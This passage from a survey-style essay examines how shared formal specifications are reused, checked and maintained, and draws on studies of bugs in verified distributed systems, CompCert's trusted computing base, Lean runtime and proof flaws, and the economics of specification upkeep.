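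There is some practical evidence that concepts are reusable. *Concept-Centric Software Development* (Wilczynski, Gregoire-Wright and Jackson, 2023) reports that the software company Palantir built a catalogue of around 150 concepts, which about 250 employees used to design three products. One concept, for embedding part of a document, map or video in a presentation, replaced several narrower ones. Many of the concepts, however, depended on each other more than the theory allows. In a university course in autumn 2025, students completed roughly 80 individual and 20 team projects, each made up of reusable concepts and application-specific synchronizations. According to Meng and colleagues, students could copy the login concepts and their standard synchronizations into a project and get a working login system.

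Both reports come from people who promote the approach, and neither measures how much of an application's behaviour came from reused concepts. The concepts are also not ready for proofs. Meng and Jackson call their specification language mostly informal, and their password concept does not define which passwords are acceptable. *Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) proposes that catalogue entries cover only a concept's core and treat common variants as optional. This makes an entry useful to more applications but leaves each application with more to specify.

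### Whether businesses could share their rules

The best argument for standard rules is that many refund policies probably differ more in their numbers than in their structure. A template could have settings for the deadline, the approval limit, the excluded goods and the method of payment. Experts could review it once and prove, for instance, that splitting a refund never avoids approval. A shop would then only have to choose the settings. The shop's policy in τ²-bench looks suitable for this. According to *PolicyGuide*, each change to an order depends on a list of conditions, with no branches, about the order's status, content, payment and confirmation. A shop that adopted the template as its official policy would also meet Krentsel and colleagues' first condition, since the template would be an authoritative document.

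Airlines are a much harder case. In the τ²-bench policy, a passenger can qualify for cancellation in four different ways, and compensation depends on the complaint, a change or cancellation, and the passenger's membership, insurance or cabin class. A template for all airlines would need settings for many such combinations, and choosing them would amount to writing a specification. Airlines also compete on these rules, for example by selling flexible tickets, so they have a reason to keep their rules different. Krentsel and colleagues recall the expert systems of earlier decades, which encoded specialists' judgement as explicit rules. As these systems grew, their rules became inconsistent and expensive to maintain.

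Standard rules therefore seem realistic for businesses that are willing to change their policy to fit the template. A small shop may gladly change its refund policy but refuse to change its prices. A useful first measurement of how common such businesses are would be to collect the written policies of a few hundred shops and count how many fit one template without changes.

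## How shared specifications are checked and how they fail

If forty shops adopt the same refund template, they also adopt any mistake in it. As an invented example, suppose forty programs have separate specifications, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong. On average, 40 · 0.1 = 4 programs have a wrong specification, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^40, or 98.5 percent. If the programs instead share one specification with a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the average falls to 40 · 0.02 = 0.8, but all forty programs fail together if that specification is wrong.

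| | Forty separate specifications | One shared specification |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failing programs | 4 | 0.8 |
| Probability that at least one fails | 98.5% | 2% |
| Probability that all forty fail | 10^−40 | 2% |

Sharing is better if every failure does the same damage, but it can be worse if simultaneous failures do disproportionate damage, for example because hospitals whose systems are down can't send patients to one another. Suppose damage grows with the square of the number of failures, so that four failures do 16 units of damage and forty do 1,600. The average damage is then 19.6 units with separate specifications (more than 16 because the number of failures varies) and 0.02 · 1,600 = 32 units with the shared one. The shared specification would do less damage on average only if its probability of being wrong were below about 1.2 percent.

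Scrutiny by many users can lower the probability that a shared specification contains an undetected mistake. Suppose the shared specification also starts with a 10 percent chance of containing a mistake, and each of the forty users has a 4 percent chance of noticing it. If they look independently, the probability that nobody notices it is 0.96^40, or about 20 percent, which leaves about a 2 percent chance of an undetected mistake. Krentsel and colleagues warn that adding more AI reviewers does not remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete documents. Likewise, nobody could have found the page-table fault in the Sail model by running its single-core emulator, however many people tried. Mistakes in separate specifications may not be independent either, since forty authors can misread the same manual in the same way.

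### What each check can miss

If a file system's specification wrongly guarantees that saved data survive a power failure, a proof about a database that relies on that guarantee will still succeed. If the guarantee is true but the specification omits it, the database proof will fail, and someone will notice.

Checking a specification against real systems can expose false guarantees. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes such a check on a system whose servers must agree on a common record. A tool checked whether the specification permitted what the running servers had done. Together with conventional tests, this uncovered serious bugs before any customer encountered them. Such checks cover only behaviour that occurs during the runs and, as with the TCP traces, do not show whether a specification permits too much.

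People can also check a specification by proving consequences they expect it to have. For example, a correct specification of sorting implies that the first element of the output is the smallest in the input. This proof fails if the author forgot to require that the output be a permutation of the input. The method detects only omissions that affect a consequence somebody thought of.

Comparing independently written versions helps if they really are independent. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes software that Framatome makes to protect nuclear reactors. Engineers draw a diagram of connected blocks, a generator translates it into C, and a second program compares the C code with the diagram. The two programs must not share any source code, because a common fault could hide an error. The comparison also needs a suitable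 definition of agreement. If two blocks do not depend on each other, either may run first, so the second program only checks that each block runs after the blocks that supply its inputs. Even independent authors can make the same mistake if the document they both start from is ambiguous.

Large proofs test a specification most thoroughly when one proof shows that an implementation satisfies it and another relies on it to verify a program. *Granite* (2026) presents a proof that a processor obeys a contract of about 700 lines, which defines what some RISC-V instructions do and what information they may leak. As with xv6's internal specifications, a false guarantee would make the proof about the processor fail, and a missing one would block a proof about software that needs it. Once someone joins the two proofs, the contract no longer has to be trusted. Most shared specifications have only one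 of these two kinds of proof, and even a large proof does not test the parts of a specification it does not use. WebAssembly's soundness proofs, for instance, did not test its arithmetic.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified distributed systems

A distributed system consists of several computers that have to cooperate even when messages get lost or machines crash. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi keep copies of the same data on several servers, which should look like a single server to their clients. Chapar stores values under keys and guarantees, for example, that anyone who can see a reply can also see the message it answers. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, tested it with disturbed networks and disks, and found 16 bugs:

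| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code connecting the verified part to network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |

They searched for mistakes in the protocols for more than eight months without finding any. Most of the bugs were in the *shim layer*, the thin layer of mostly unverified code between the verified part and the operating system. The proofs relied on assumptions about this layer that were false:

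- *Duplicate messages.* Chapar's protocol assumed a reliable network, but its servers used UDP, which can deliver a packet twice. The second copy of an old update could overwrite a newer value.
- *Crashes while saving.* Verdi regularly saved a snapshot of its data, but it emptied the old file before the new one was safely on disk. A crash in between destroyed both.
- *Memory.* If a recovering Verdi server was more than 500,000 requests behind, a function generated from verified code ran out of stack memory and crashed the leading server. The proof did not cover memory use.

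Nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang.

The error in IronFleet's specification concerned repeated requests. Suppose a client asks a counter to add 1, and the network delivers the request twice. IronFleet's server recognised the duplicate, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check by changing seven lines, and the proof still succeeded. They then combined the specification with the counter's and proved that a single operation could take the counter to any value. They also built a tool that finds such omissions by breaking programs at random. It needed an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts to find this one, depending on the function. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not regard it as a bug. They argued that linearizability, the guarantee they had proved, does not include executing each request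 only once, and that the application could filter out duplicates. They added a comment to say so.

Two of the tool bugs together caused IronFleet's tools to report every program as verified, even one with a false assertion. The package contained a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed. The program that ran the prover stopped reading its output before the line that reported the crash.

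The results support verification where it was applied. Fonseca and colleagues counted 555 bug reports from one year in four widely used unverified systems, 12 of them about protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because the verified systems were small research prototypes, but they offer a plausible reason for the difference. A bug in verified code survives only if the specification or the tools contain a matching mistake, whereas a single mistake in a shim layer is enough to cause a bug. All three projects had written their own shim layers, and the researchers recommend reusable ones with formal specifications. Sharing such layers might therefore have prevented some of the failures in these systems.

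Later findings fit the same pattern. In April 2026, the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described 105 million test runs on lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code, but a file with a false size could crash its unverified archive reader. They also exposed an error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n. For the largest 64-bit number, n = 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps around:

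24 + (2^64 − 1) = 23 (mod 2^64)

So the runtime reserved 23 bytes and could then write far more. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* makes a related point about Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses. Raft's shared formal specification covers only the core of the protocol, and programmers still make mistakes in the rest. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

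### What CompCert's proof leaves trusted

CompCert's theorem says that the compiled program does only what the C source allows. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, list what has to be right for this to be true of the code that finally runs:

| Stage | Trusted part | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Rocq's checker, and the tool that turns Rocq definitions into an executable compiler | None that affected CompCert |
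| Reading C | The formal definition of C, and unverified steps that prepare the source text | A few rare cases |
| Writing assembly | Models of the processors, and code that expands and prints instructions | Most of the errors |
| Running | Assembler, linker, libraries, and conventions for calling other code | Not examined in detail |

They found no errors in the verified parts of CompCert. One error in the front end affected a program with two arrays of the same name, the first of 3 bytes and the second of 4. CompCert used the size of the first, but the C standard required the size of the second. In a version of CompCert for Kalray's KVX processor, the printer wrote "nand" instructions as "and", which gives the opposite result. Programs rarely use "nand", but randomly generated tests revealed the mistake.

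CompCert's proof treated copying a block of memory as a single instruction, which unverified code later expanded into real instructions. On four kinds of processor, this expansion was wrong when certain registers coincided, and the compiler produced faulty code without a warning.

Other errors were in the specifications of such combined instructions, which have to list every register that the expansion overwrites. The lists were incomplete for three kinds of processor. This apparently did no harm, because CompCert never kept lasting data in the unlisted registers, but a false guarantee in a shared specification can remain harmless for years until a new user relies on it. For example, compilers often save time in functions that call no others by leaving the return address in its register. If someone had added this optimisation on two of these processors, the proof would still have succeeded,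 but the compiler would have produced wrong code.

Monniaux and Boulmé found no CompCert error that came from Rocq's translation tool, but they observe that researchers pay much attention to removing the tool from the trusted base. They would rather see the processor models and calling conventions tested against real machines. They also propose letting verified code choose between simpler instructions, so that the unverified code would have fewer cases to distinguish.

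Berard and Kreckel report that a research version of CompCert now uses a proved step to break each memory copy into small pieces, so only the direct translation of each piece into assembly is still trusted without proof. The change also made the functions that distribute input signals run 1.64 times as fast on average on 82 processors from a reactor protection system. Framatome has not yet moved the change into its product.

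### Two sound specifications that do not fit together

In 1995, David Garlan and colleagues reported on a system they had built from components designed for reuse. Shaw (2026) recalls in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that they had serious trouble connecting the parts. The components expected different message protocols, and several were written as if they controlled the main event loop, which waits for events such as mouse clicks and calls the code that handles them. The components' developers had documented them in good faith but did not realise that these assumptions would conflict with those made in other components.

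Formal specifications can conflict in the same way. For components A and B, suppose people have proved:

ControlsLoop(A) ⇒ Correct(A)

ControlsLoop(B) ⇒ Correct(B)

Both theorems are true, but nobody can use both in the same system because only one component can control the loop. A proof assistant can detect the conflict if someone states the assumptions and tries to prove them for the combined system, but it can't detect an assumption that nobody wrote down. Adding both assumptions as axioms instead contradicts the rule that only one component has control, which makes every statement provable.

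Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows the danger of a specification and its implementation disagreeing. Lean had two versions of a function that extracts part of a text, a logical definition for proofs and compiled code for speed. For an enormous starting position, the logical definition returned an empty text and the compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's core checker was not at fault, and a list of the proof's axioms showed that the proof also relied on the compiler. Lean's developers removed the disagreement within five days.

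A conflict can also arise when one word has two meanings. The KVX processor has a load instruction that returns 0 if the address is invalid, and the developers of CompCert's KVX version modeled it that way, following the manual. On the processor, an address is invalid if it lies outside the memory pages available to the program. In CompCert's definition of memory, an address just past the end of an array is also invalid. If that address was still within the program's pages, the processor would return whatever was stored there, but the result in the model was always 0. The developers corrected the model by leaving the value undefined.

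Different proof assistants add another obstacle. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of seL4, on why the project did not use CompCert to complete its proof. The seL4 proofs are in Isabelle and CompCert's are in Rocq, and Heiser could not be certain that both made the same assumptions about C. He preferred to compile with GCC and check the result against the source.

Differences between proof assistants matter less now. Sail generates its models for several of them, and agents have ported CompCert and the xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean. SafeJIT's proof uses a Lean port of Iris, a widely used logic for concurrent programs, as Ebner describes. But translators can introduce errors, as Sail's Lean translator did, and a faithful port keeps the original assumptions. For example, a theorem that relies on signed addition wrapping on overflow, as it does in CompCert, may not hold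 under the C standard, whichever proof assistant checks it. To combine proofs based on two definitions of C, someone has to prove that the definitions agree on the programs in question.

### Who pays for upkeep

Specifications need maintenance even when nobody finds a mistake, because the hardware, the software and the proof tools around them change. Krentsel and colleagues recommend recording important assumptions, monitoring them and giving them version numbers. According to the CompCert project, each of its four releases between May 2024 and February 2026 included work to keep up with new versions of Rocq.

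Maintaining a public specification may be hard to fund because anyone can use it without contributing. Suppose upkeep takes 12 person-months a year and saves each of forty companies one person-month. Together they save 40 person-months, but no company would do 12 person-months of work to save one. Splitting the work equally would require only 0.3 person-months from each company, but each does better if the others do the work.

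The French research institute Inria developed CompCert, and since 2014 the company AbsInt has sold commercial licences and support for it. This works because some customers must satisfy a regulator. In early 2026, CompCert was qualified for a flight computer in ATR 42 and 72 aircraft, after what the project calls a huge effort by AbsInt with guidance from Airbus. Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*, which carries AbsInt's announcement, explains that proofs about the source code can now replace some tests of the compiled program. Customers can weigh that saving against the price. Maintainers of a file format or network protocol definition rarely have anything comparable to sell.

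RISC-V International, an association with paid staff and volunteers, spreads the cost. *It's the Specification, Stupid!* argues that society must create the incentives for its proposed core set of specifications. It compares the 100 to 120 person-years of work the set would take with the more than $1 trillion a year that the United States spends on fixing poor software. At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, the set would cost at most $36 million. The article does not estimate how much of the $1 trillion the set would save, or what upkeep would cost after the first version.

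Whoever pays for a shared specification may also want a say in changes to it. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that an organisation whose code fails a proof shortly before a release may weaken the specification until the proof succeeds. This is hard to spot because it looks like ordinary engineering judgement, so the article recommends reviewing changes to specifications as strictly as changes to code that affects security. When a specification is shared, one company trying to meet a deadline could weaken the guarantee for everyone, so the reviewers should include users who have no stake in that release.
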